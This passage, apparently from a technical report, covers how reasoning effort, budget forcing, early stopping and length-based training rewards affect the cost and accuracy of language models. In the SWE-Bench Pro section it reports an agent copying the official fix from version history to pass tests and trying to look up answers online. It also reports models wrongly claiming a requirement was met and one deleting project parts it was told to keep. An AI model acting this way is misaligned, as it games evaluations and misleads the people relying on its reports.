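Valuing the user's waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average wage for all US occupations, raises the cost of Sol's $1.24 task at xhigh to $4.62, of which waiting makes up 73%. This estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while the model generates text, so it overstates the cost for anyone who starts an agent and turns to something else. It also leaves out the time that tools take to run, which would raise the cost.

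### A multiplier or a ceiling

Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves like a fixed multiplier on computation, for easy and hard tasks alike. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, six kinds of reasoning problem from experiments on people, including sums, syllogisms and judgments about causes. For each kind, they divided the average trace length at high effort by the average at low effort.

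Changing the effort level made almost no difference to trace length on arithmetic (a ratio of about 1.0). It made more difference on some of the longer logic problems, but the change was still small compared with the differences between kinds of problem. The six kinds of problem kept the same order from shortest to longest trace at every level, and the correlation with the order of human response times was about 0.89 each time. Hu and Wang infer that the effort level sets an upper limit on reasoning, while what a model learned in training determines how much reasoning it does within that limit.

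The two accounts differ on easy problems. A problem that takes 100 tokens of reasoning at low effort would still take 100 at high effort if higher effort only raises a ceiling, say from 2,000 tokens to 10,000. It would take 300 if higher effort triples the computation. The gpt-oss results on sums fit the ceiling account, while the results on tasks that Sun and colleagues' models solved at every effort level fit the multiplier account.

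Both could be right about the models and tasks they cover. A model solving a one-line sum has almost no reasoning to cut at low effort or add at high effort. An agent can always open another file or run another test, and those calls account for much of the extra cost that Sun and colleagues measured. Developers also build effort levels in different ways. Kimi K3's training penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem, while Inkling's penalised every token.

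The ceiling is an interpretation based on indirect evidence, because Hu and Wang did not find a point at which the models hit a limit. A learned preference for shorter traces at low effort could produce the same results on problems this easy. "Not a dial" is therefore too strong as a general description of effort, given how much cost and scores change with effort on harder work.

### More searching and more checking

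Higher effort can lead an agent to solve a task in a different way. Because of a flaw in the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the model can sometimes find the official fix in the version history of the software it has to repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh.

In one case, Sol at "none" worked out a repair from the problem description and the code, in 15 calls and for $0.19. At xhigh it did the same, then searched the version history, found the official fix and overwrote its own repair with a copy. It then ran the official tests and confirmed that the two files matched exactly. The xhigh run took 27 calls and cost $1.00, and both runs count as successes.

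Sun and colleagues' corrected version removes the history and blocks most internet access. Sol still tried to look up answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the restrictions stopped it. All eight models scored lower in the corrected version at their highest effort level, by 11 to 30 percentage points. Sol no longer benefited from higher effort. It solved 59.1% of tasks at both low and xhigh, compared with 61.4% and 77.3% in the original. Most of the other models still improved with effort. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, went from 54.5% at low to 72.7% at max. These figures are imprecise because there were only 44 tasks, but they are reason enough to distrust a gain from effort on any benchmark where the agent can reach the answers.

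A programmer at work would often be right to look for an existing fix. It's a problem when the model is being tested on whether it can write the fix itself, or when the customer has asked for original work.

The other change is that the model checks its work more. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs, using a fixed list of agent behaviours. As effort rose, evaluation grew more than any other group of behaviours. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. Sun and colleagues chose tasks whose outcome stayed the same, so by definition the extra checks made no difference to the outcome in either group. But the figures show that checking increases even on tasks where it isn't needed, much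 as models can go on reasoning after they have reached a correct answer.

A model can also check the wrong thing. In a Terminal-Bench task about inserting a piece of DNA, Sol at xhigh effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the benchmark's test of that requirement. The low-effort run passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive data from a software project. At max effort it checked more than at its lower level, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a part that the task required it to keep. The lower-effort run passed again. These are individual cases and may be partly due to chance, but they show that a model's own report of success can't safely replace a separate test.

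### Starting low and escalating after a failure

If low effort is enough for many tasks, an obvious way to save money is to try it first. Sun and colleagues call their version of this naïve laddering. It has three steps:

1. Run the task at the lowest reasoning level.
2. Test the result with a check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a program that runs the repaired software.
3. If the result fails, start again from scratch at the highest level, and pay for both runs.

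They reconstructed the results of this procedure from existing runs rather than running it live. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving across models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% on the tasks in this comparison, and its cost fell by 17.4%. Three other models also became cheaper to run there. The remaining four became more expensive, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's cost rose by 88.3%.

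Whether escalation saves money depends on how often the first attempt works. If c_low and c_high are the average costs of a run at each level and p is the share of tasks that low effort solves, the expected cost is

c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

This is less than c_high whenever p is greater than c_low / c_high. If a low-effort run costs 40% as much as a high-effort one, escalation pays off once low effort solves more than 40% of the tasks. In practice the saving is smaller than the formula predicts. Sol solves 76.4% of Terminal-Bench at low effort, and xhigh costs about 2.5 times as much on the tasks it always solves, so the predicted saving is about 37%. The actual saving is less than half that, probably because the tasks that fail at low effort are also the expensive ones at xhigh.

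Sun and colleagues report that escalation matched or beat the highest level's success rate for every model and benchmark. The set-up guarantees this, because escalation is reconstructed from recorded runs and succeeds if either run does, so it can't do worse than the high-effort run alone. They also used the DeepSWE runs to make a fairer comparison, in which every strategy gets two attempts. The table shows the success rate and average cost per task, where "top" means xhigh, or max for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's lowest level with reasoning is "high".

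| Model | Lowest, then lowest | Lowest, then top | Top, then top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Two attempts at the top effort level solve the most tasks for every model. For Sol, escalation lowers the solve rate by about 3 percentage points and the cost by 37%, a trade-off many customers would accept. For Luna, it lowers the solve rate by 13.5 points and saves 12 cents, because the first attempt at low effort almost always fails.

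Escalation also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Benchmarks have one, and so do some real jobs, such as writing code that has good tests. A customer who wants a legal summary or a market analysis usually has no such check, and asking the model whether its answer is right brings back the problem in the DNA task. The second attempt must also start from a clean copy, because running the task again won't undo any emails sent or files deleted in the first.

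The alternative is to choose the right effort level before starting. Sun and colleagues gave models task descriptions and asked them to pick the lowest effort level that would solve each task. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones. Without an external check, customers are better off running a sample of their own tasks several times at each of two or three levels and comparing the results and total cost.

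## Ending or prolonging the reasoning during generation

An effort level makes a longer or shorter trace more likely but doesn't fix its length. Whoever runs the model can control the length directly by inserting the trace's end marker early or preventing the model from generating it. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced this technique in *s1* (January 2025) and called it budget forcing.

### Budget forcing step by step

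1. The program counts tokens from the start of the trace.
2. If the count reaches a maximum, the program appends the end marker, optionally with the words "Final Answer:". The model then writes an answer from whatever working it has.
3. If the model is about to generate the end marker before a minimum length, the program blocks it and appends "Wait". The model carries on from there.
4. The program repeats step 3 until the trace is long enough or has had a set number of extensions.

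The cut can be gradual. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a version that makes a line break and the end marker more probable once about 95% of the budget is used, and forces them only at the limit.

In one example from *s1*, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. The program appends "Wait", and the model rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

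Muennighoff and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on only 1,000 reasoning traces. Forced extension raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, ahead of OpenAI's o1-preview at 44.6%. These scores are now dated, and the gain was only two problems on a 30-problem test. The evidence for choosing "Wait" is similarly thin. With two extensions, the model solved 16 AIME problems using "Wait" and 15 using "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word. Adding some word seems to matter, since blocking the marker without one lowered the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 93.0% to 90.2%. The improvement on AIME levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into loops.

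Capping the reasoning was more dependable than extending it. Budget forcing kept the reasoning within its token limit in every test run, while stating the limit in the prompt worked in only 40% of runs because the model couldn't reliably count tokens.

### What a hard cut does to accuracy

*ThinkBit* (2026) reports the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on MATH-500 under hard cuts, where a program forces an answer after a set number of reasoning tokens.

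| Reasoning tokens | 1k | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | up to 32k, not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 74.2 | 77.0 | 82.4 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 90.2 |

Capping the reasoning at 16k tokens barely lowers the score here, but capping it at 1k lowers it by 16 points. A cap can even raise the score of a model that often fails to finish. A heavily compressed version of the same model scored 27.8% when left alone and 41.4% when forced to answer after 1k tokens, because a forced guess is sometimes right on a problem the model would otherwise never finish.

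The answer needs its own token allowance. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), reasoning and answer shared a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 99.0% when the output finished by itself and 31.8% when the limit cut it off. Part of that gap is due to difficulty, since harder problems tend to need longer traces. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the serving program vLLM instead ended the reasoning after 512 tokens and left up to 1,500 more for the answer. In nine of twelve combinations of model and task, clearly fewer outputs broke off midway and more contained a readable answer. That comparison also quadrupled the total allowance, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the forced ending.

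### When the working moves into the answer

Limiting the length of the reasoning trace doesn't limit the length of the whole response. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied budget forcing to small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces. With a cap of 500 reasoning tokens, total responses on MATH-500 often ran to about 2,000 tokens or more, which was longer than with a cap of 1,000.

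This happens because the model does the missing work after the marker that ends its reasoning. Suppose a model is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and a program ends the reasoning after the first division, which leaves a remainder of 147. The model can't state the divisor yet, so it may write the other two divisions into its answer. The program has stopped counting tokens by then, and the model may write the steps out more fully than it would have in its reasoning.

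In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested two programs, DEER and DynaSoR, on four open models. Both programs insert an end marker into the reasoning trace once the model seems to have settled on an answer. Some outputs continued reasoning after the inserted marker and later produced a second one. This happened in 1% to 3% of outputs from Qwen3-14B and 23% to 34% of those from QwQ-32B. In the case the researchers examined most closely, a second marker never appeared when the model had ended the trace without intervention, and it appeared more often when the program cut off more of the trace. The word "Wait" appeared repeatedly in the text before the second marker but rarely after it.

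The extra text uses up much of the saving. The table gives Koh and colleagues' average token counts and accuracy over five benchmarks.

| Model and method | Trace | Answer | Total | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-14B, full reasoning | 4,156 | 547 | 4,703 | 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-14B, DynaSoR | 2,284 | 1,761 | 4,045 | 74.0 |
| QwQ-32B, full reasoning | 4,868 | 636 | 5,504 | 83.1 |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 2,707 | 2,282 | 4,989 | 83.2 |

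DynaSoR shortened R1-Distill-14B's trace by 45% but the whole response by only 14%. For QwQ-32B with DEER, the figures are 44% and 9%.

Counting second markers probably understates how much reasoning moves into the answer. When the smallest model, R1-Distill-1.5B, had to skip reasoning, it produced a second marker in only 3.4% of outputs, yet its answers averaged 2,138 tokens, compared with 769 after a full trace. Most of the reasoning in those longer answers seems to have come without a second marker.

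Simple changes to the inserted text can shorten answers. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, adding the end marker twice cut the average answer from 1,252 tokens to 761 without changing accuracy. Placing a phrase that announces the answer just before the marker cut it to 444 tokens and slightly raised accuracy. Banning a second marker lengthened answers to 2,189 tokens, because the model kept reasoning without a way to finish.

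Some of the reasoning that moves into the answer is necessary, though. Koh and colleagues also increased the model's attention to the inserted marker. On the 99 MATH-500 problems where R1-Distill-14B had kept reasoning in its answer, this roughly halved the length of the answers but lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. *EntroCut* (2026) takes the opposite approach and lets the model continue solving the problem in its answer, on the grounds that answers digress less than reasoning traces.

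Tests of a cap should therefore count the whole response. Zhang and colleagues suggest making the token that ends the output more probable throughout, instead of cutting the output off at a fixed point. They had noticed that when their models got stuck in a loop, this token was among the five most probable at the end of a repetition in 87.5% of cases, but the models kept generating other tokens instead. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from *s1*, average length on MATH-500 fell from 4,843 tokens to 3,591 with budget forcing and to 1,984 with this method. Accuracy stayed at about 77%.

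### Whether a forced extension helps

Adding "Wait" gives the model a chance to correct a wrong answer, but also a chance to abandon a right one. If p is the share of answers that are already right, f the share of wrong answers that the extension fixes and b the share of right answers that it breaks, accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × f − p × b

When half of the model's answers are right before the extension (p = 0.5), as with the *s1* model on AIME, the extension raises accuracy if the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than the share of right answers it makes wrong. At p = 0.9, the first share must be more than nine times the second. Forced extension therefore helps less as models improve, unless they also become much less likely to change right answers to wrong ones.

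In a later test, *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) applied up to 20 forced continuations to models from the R1-Distill family. Accuracy fell steadily as average reasoning grew from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000. These models already re-examine their work at length, so an extra "Wait" may mostly have produced repetition. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token whose effect the model learns through reinforcement learning.

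Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 525 long traces from the *s1* project, then used reinforcement learning on GSM8K problems to reward answers that were correct, short and complete. In testing, the program allowed 256 reasoning tokens per step and joined the steps with "Wait". The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent, with average tokens in brackets.

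| Setting | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 32 (224) | 32 (638) | 43 (268) |
| 4 steps | 50 (726) | 54 (1,317) | 65 (677) |
| 16 steps | 52 (3,389) | 62 (4,128) | 67 (2,681) |
| No forcing | 58 (508) | 67 (5,158) | 65 (669) |

Across all the forced settings, reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 9.2 points and cut its token use by 41.9%. It also reduced the share of steps that broke off before giving an answer from 75–87% to 27–37%, which is still high.

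The last row makes budget forcing look much less useful. Without forcing, the final model scored 65% with 669 tokens. Forcing sixteen steps added two points but used four times as many tokens, and the original model did worse at every forced setting than without forcing. The improvement came almost entirely from the training, which rewarded short answers. The evidence is also limited to one very small model and one easy benchmark. Tarunokusumo and Cunha did not report scores on harder benchmarks because the model did too poorly on them.

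### Reasoning past a correct answer

A fixed cap sets the same limit for every problem, although some traces reach the answer long before they end. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) at Beihang University and ByteDance measured how often this happens. They split each trace into steps and divided the position of the first step containing the correct answer by the total number of steps. For three open models on MATH-500, this ratio was below 1 in more than half of the correct responses. In one case, the model had the answer after 500 tokens and wrote 452 more.

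That measure requires the answer key and covers only responses that ended up correct. In those responses, any checking after the first correct step looks wasted, while checking that corrected a wrong answer counts as part of the path to that step. The result shows that some tokens could be saved, but a program monitoring a trace without the answer key can't tell which ones.

Huang and colleagues argue that the model's own probabilities contain a usable stop signal. Their search method keeps several partial traces and scores each by its average log-probability per token:

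Φ = (1/k) × Σ log p(token i)

where k is the number of tokens so far. With a width of four, the search tries the eight most probable next tokens for each of four traces and keeps the four best-scoring results. It stops when one of them reaches the end marker. On 100 MATH-500 problems, this raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84% to 92% and shortened its responses from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. When the search scored traces by their latest token alone, responses were shorter still, at 2,129 tokens, but accuracy dropped to 79%. In wider searches that used the average, the end marker was consistently the top candidate when it appeared.

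They conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop, but the results support only the narrower claim that a model's probabilities can pick out a short, probably correct trace from several. A model writing a single trace has no others to compare it with. The search also uses more compute than it saves, because it runs four traces at once and the 2,609-token figure includes only the one it returns.

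SAGE, their practical version, searches by whole reasoning steps instead of single tokens. They also used it in training, where it supplied two of every eight sample responses, so that the trained model could write shorter traces without search. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 91.6% to 93.0% and length fell from 3,871 tokens to 2,141. The same training without SAGE gave 92.0% and 3,219 tokens. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's responses halved in length to 9,183 tokens and its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 66.0%, though The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes this as no loss of accuracy.

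### Stopping when the answer seems settled

Early-stopping methods look for a sign that the reasoning is finished and then insert the end marker. They differ mainly in the sign they use:

- DynaSoR requests a trial answer at fixed intervals and stops when the answers agree.
- DEER requests one when the model writes "Wait" and stops if the model assigns it a high enough probability.
- EntroCut uses entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.
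- DTSR, from *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), has the model judge whether its reasoning so far is sufficient.
- PUMA, from *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), looks for steps that only repeat earlier conclusions and then checks a trial answer.

If trial answers to the divisor problem are 7, 21, 21 and 21, DynaSoR might stop there. But the model may still be reasoning when its trial answers agree. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) found that in the first tenth of a trace, rewording the request for a trial answer changed the answer 54% of the time, so many early answers exist only because the program prompted the model for one. With a rule that saved 32% of the tokens, one stop in nine locked in an answer that the model would later have dropped. Of these 216 stops, 155 prevented a correction and only 16 preserved a right answer that the full trace would have lost. The 32%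 also doesn't account for the tokens spent on trial answers.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on five open models and did count those tokens. To test every method on the same reasoning, they recorded each trace once and replayed it. The table gives percent accuracy for two of the models.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b, maths and science | Qwen3.5-9B, maths and science | gpt-oss-20b, code | Qwen3.5-9B, code |
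|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82.4 | 82.1 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| DEER | 77.3 | 74.0 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| EntroCut | 77.3 | 74.1 | 47.8 | 38.5 |
| DTSR variant | 70.4 | 53.9 | 46.4 | 34.2 |
| No reasoning | 38.1 | 51.3 | 38.5 | 35.6 |

PUMA lost less in maths and science, scoring 79.9% and 78.4%, but used more tokens on gpt-oss-20b relative to what it achieved. The most cautious method, Statistical Early Exit, kept full accuracy but saved few tokens. No method was best everywhere. Code is especially hard for methods that rely on trial answers, because a trial answer is a whole program of about 600 tokens and usually starts with the same few lines whether or not the model has solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues also found that some early stops gave a correct answer with too little reasoning to support it, which matters if people will read the trace.

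They estimate the room for improvement by choosing, with hindsight, the smallest budget that gave each question a correct answer. This raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy in maths and science to 89.4%, higher than with full reasoning. A real stopping rule shouldn't be expected to match that figure, because the hindsight method gets several tries at each question and needs only one to succeed. On a factuality test of mostly yes-or-no questions, the same method raised another model's accuracy from 54.0% to 73.0%, but much of that gain could be due to lucky guesses.

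### Compliance, accuracy and access compared

| Method | Compliance | Accuracy | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cut | Exact for the trace, but not for the whole response | Falls as the cap tightens; can rise if the model tends to loop | Ability to close the trace |
| Forced extension | Guarantees more tokens, but not useful ones | Small gain in *s1*, losses on R1-Distill models | Ability to block a token and continue the trace |
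| Adaptive stop | Length varies with the problem, so it can't promise a token count | Often several points below full reasoning; results on code vary widely | Ability to close the trace, plus whatever the stopping rule reads |

A hard cut suits users who must limit the length of the reasoning trace, provided they cap the answer separately. Users who want to generate fewer tokens on average can use an adaptive stop if they can test it on the actual model and task. Current evidence gives only weak support for forcing a model to reason longer.

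Adaptive methods differ in how much access to the model they require. Among those compared in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), the simplest rules use only trial answers. PUMA also needs the reasoning text and token probabilities, and Thought Calibration uses the model's internal activations, which normally means running the model oneself.

Customers of a hosted open model can still make a hard cut if the host returns the trace. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) did this in two ways through the hosting company Together AI. The first is to paste the shortened trace into a new request with reasoning switched off and ask for an immediate answer. The second is to send the trace back as the model's own reasoning, close it and let the model write the answer. The second method is closer to true budget forcing, but it works only if the host accepts raw text in the model's own format.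 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't return the raw trace, so their customers can't use either method.

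## Training a model to keep to a requested length

Cutting off a reasoning trace may force the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. A model that could keep to a requested number of tokens could fit its reasoning within the limit, so developers have tried including length in the training reward.

### Budgets stated in the prompt

Marjanović and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 with a token budget written into each prompt. The model frequently exceeded the budget, often by a wide margin, and its accuracy didn't rise in proportion to the extra tokens.

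Newer models have the same problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on grade-school word problems and found that it used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Asking for four times as many tokens produced 1.7 times as many, but the length depended mostly on the problem. Accuracy was the same at every budget. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) similarly reports that in programming, a budget in the prompt can affect the length of the reasoning but can't reliably limit it.

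### A reward for matching the length

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on computers contributed by volunteers. For every training problem, the program picked a target length and added an instruction to think for that many tokens before responding. It then scored each output as follows:

total reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

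- The task reward is 1 if the answer passes an automatic check and 0 if it doesn't.
- The target length is the number of tokens in the instruction.
- The actual length is the number of tokens in the response.
- α is the price of each token of deviation, which they set at 0.0003.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap matters, so a response 500 tokens too short loses as much as one 500 tokens too long.

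Suppose the target is 2,000 tokens. A correct answer that takes 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.7, while a wrong answer that takes exactly 2,000 scores 0. A correct answer scores higher than that wrong answer as long as its length is within 1 / 0.0003, or about 3,333 tokens, of the target.

The instruction mentions only thinking, but the penalty counts the whole response, so moving the working into the answer saves nothing.

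### L1's exact and maximum targets

This reward comes from earlier work on a much smaller model. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems with target lengths drawn at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens. After 700 steps, this produced L1-Exact, which is trained to match the requested length.

For users who only want an upper limit, they trained L1-Exact for another 120 steps with a different reward:

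reward = c × clip(α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. A correct answer gets 0.5 at the limit, 1 if it is 1,667 or more tokens below the limit, and 0 if it is 1,667 or more tokens above. A wrong answer gets 0 at any length. The resulting model, L1-Max, can use fewer tokens on easy problems, whereas L1-Exact may use extra tokens to reach its target.

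On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was about 3% away from the target. This figure understates the error because outputs that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, which avoids this problem, was 18.4%, or nearly 380 tokens on a request for 2,048. The average deviation rose to 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge questions. The largest errors came from long targets on knowledge questions, which don't need much reasoning. A further 500 training steps cut the root-mean-square error on mathematics to 10.0% but slightly lowered accuracy at long targets.

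At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than DeepScaleR under budget forcing. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to L1 fitting its reasoning to the limit, whereas budget forcing often cuts reasoning off midway. The comparison favours L1 somewhat, because DeepScaleR had learned to write traces of up to 24,000 tokens, while L1's training stopped every output at about 4,000. Some of the gain may come from that shorter training limit rather than the length reward.

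To measure the length reward's effect on accuracy, the researchers also trained DeepScaleR with the 4,000-token limit but without the reward. On average, L1-Exact scored about 1% below this version and L1-Max matched it. The difference was larger on hard problems. The table gives accuracy in percent on two years of the AIME competition.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, original | 40.2 | 27.3 |
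| DeepScaleR, 4,000-token training limit | 32.1 | 25.4 |
| L1-Exact | 24.8 | 22.5 |
| L1-Max | 27.3 | 21.5 |

A shorter target also changes how the model reasons. L1 used words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as often in its 4,096-token outputs as in its 512-token ones. In one example, L1-Exact had to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With a target of 512 tokens, it set the problem up correctly but wrongly added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and answered 625.6. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, checked the square root and gave the correct answer, 540.

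### Tolerance bands and fixed targets

Marjanović and colleagues ran a small training experiment on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt set a budget, such as 300 tokens, and allowed a margin of 100 tokens either way. Training made the model much better at keeping to its budget, but its accuracy stayed below that of a model trained without a budget.

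Of the length rewards compared, one called MaxDiff gave the best balance between length and accuracy. Its name and the margin in the prompt suggest that it accepts any length within that margin. If so, a trace of 380 tokens would earn the same length reward as one of 300, while L1's exact reward would keep pushing the model towards 300. Allowing a margin may reduce accuracy less because the model can use a few more tokens to finish a calculation.

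In one example, the model has to make 18 from 73, 91 and 36. It tries (73 − 91) + 36, which equals 18, but miscalculates the result as 28 and moves on. It soon finds the same sum in a different order, notes that it is still within the 300-token budget and checks its answer again. In other traces, the model keeps to the budget without mentioning it.

Jaghouar and colleagues also simplified the task by using only a few target lengths. One training run used 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the main run used five targets from 2,000 to 10,000. The length penalty fell quickly in trials with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but much more slowly with the 32-billion-parameter model, which had not learned to keep strictly to its budget when training ended. They therefore tested the final model only with a target of 10,000 tokens. It scored 78.8% on AIME 2024, against 76.6% for the model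 they started from, but this is little evidence of control over length.

They don't know why the larger model learned so slowly, but suggest that a heavier penalty might have helped. Two other differences could also matter. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was less than a third of L1's. The starting model, QwQ-32B, had already been through reinforcement learning, which they suspect made further training less stable.

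### Telling the model how much budget remains

L1 and INTELLECT-2 receive the target length once, in the prompt, and get no count of the tokens they have used so far. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds regular updates on the remaining budget during generation. A program divides the budget into eight equal parts and inserts a control token into the model's context as the model reaches each new part. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, a control token appears every 500 tokens and indicates that seven eighths of the budget remain, then six eighths, and so on.

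The control tokens stand for fractions of the budget, so the same eight work for any budget. Wen and colleagues also tried inserting control tokens at fixed intervals. An interval of 50 tokens, which requires 200 different control tokens for a budget of 10,000, worked less well than an interval of 250, and the eight fractions worked best.

The model first learns what the control tokens mean from 41,000 worked solutions. The budget for each is the solution's length rounded up to the next multiple of 50. Most solutions therefore end just before the limit, which teaches the model to stop when it has finished and not to pad the text. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward made of three parts: 0.7 for a correct answer, 0.15 for the right format and up to 0.15 for length. The length part is

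0.15 × max(1 − γ × ((budget − actual length) / budget)², 0)

where γ is 1 for outputs within the budget and 16 for outputs over it. An output that is 25% under budget keeps 94% of the length reward, while one that is 25% over loses all of it. Training starts with a budget of 6,000 tokens, reduces it in stages to 2,000 and ends with a mixture.

The table shows how a 1.5-billion-parameter model performed on MATH-500 after the first stage and after the full training.

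| Measure | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within budget, first stage (%) | 47.0 | 67.8 | 76.2 | 85.6 |
| Finished within budget, full training (%) | 79.8 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 97.2 |
| Accuracy, first stage (%) | 79.6 | 85.2 | 86.0 | 84.6 |
| Accuracy, full training (%) | 81.6 | 84.8 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

The later stages greatly improved compliance and barely changed accuracy. At a requested length of 2,000 tokens, though, one output in five still ran over. The test program cut those outputs off and allowed 50 more tokens for an answer, so the accuracy figures depend partly on this cutoff. Anyone with a firm limit would need the same safeguard.

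Across MATH-500 and AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, BudgetThinker was on average 4.2% more accurate than the original model under the same cuts. It was 5.7% more accurate than ThinkPrune, which trains a model with progressively smaller token limits and often leaves much of its budget unused. On the harder AIME 2024, there was almost no difference. BudgetThinker scored 16.25% with 2,000 tokens and 28.90% with 10,000, while the original model scored 14.80% and 28.88%.

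A developer can also train a model to keep to a requested length without reinforcement learning. *CtrlCoT* (2026) collects solutions of different lengths to the same problem, adds each solution's approximate token count to the prompt, and trains the model to reproduce that solution. *Thinking Economically* (2026) suggests that such supervised training may be more stable than reinforcement learning with a length penalty. It may also give up some accuracy, since Wen and colleagues' model did worse at every budget they tested when they left out the reinforcement learning.

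### When a length reward favours wrong answers

The three rewards give the same output quite different scores. In this invented example, the target is 2,000 tokens and every output has the right format.

| Output | L1-Exact and INTELLECT-2 | L1-Max | BudgetThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
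| Correct, 6,000 tokens | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

Under the first reward, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens scores below a wrong one of the requested length, so the model may learn to guess on problems that need long reasoning. This rarely happened with L1 because its outputs couldn't exceed about 4,000 tokens. INTELLECT-2 allowed up to 32,000, so it could happen much more often there. BudgetThinker avoids the problem by limiting the length part of the reward to 0.15, but then scores an answer of 3,000 tokens no higher than one of 6,000.

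A length penalty can also reinforce wrong answers to problems that the model never solves. Suppose all four attempts at a problem are wrong, with lengths of 2,000, 2,500, 3,000 and 3,500 tokens. With the task reward alone, all four would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. With INTELLECT-2's penalty, they get 0, −0.15, −0.30 and −0.45. DeepSeek's advantage formula, which compares each output with its group, turns these rewards into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update then makes the 2,000-token wrong answer more probable because it has the requested length. L1-Max avoids this by multiplying the length term by correctness.

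*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes methods that penalise length more on easy problems than on hard ones, so that the model can still reason at length when it needs to. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a version that bases the penalty on how often the model solves each problem. Such rewards suit developers who want shorter traces on average, but they don't teach a model to keep to a length the user chooses.

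### Requests beyond the trained range

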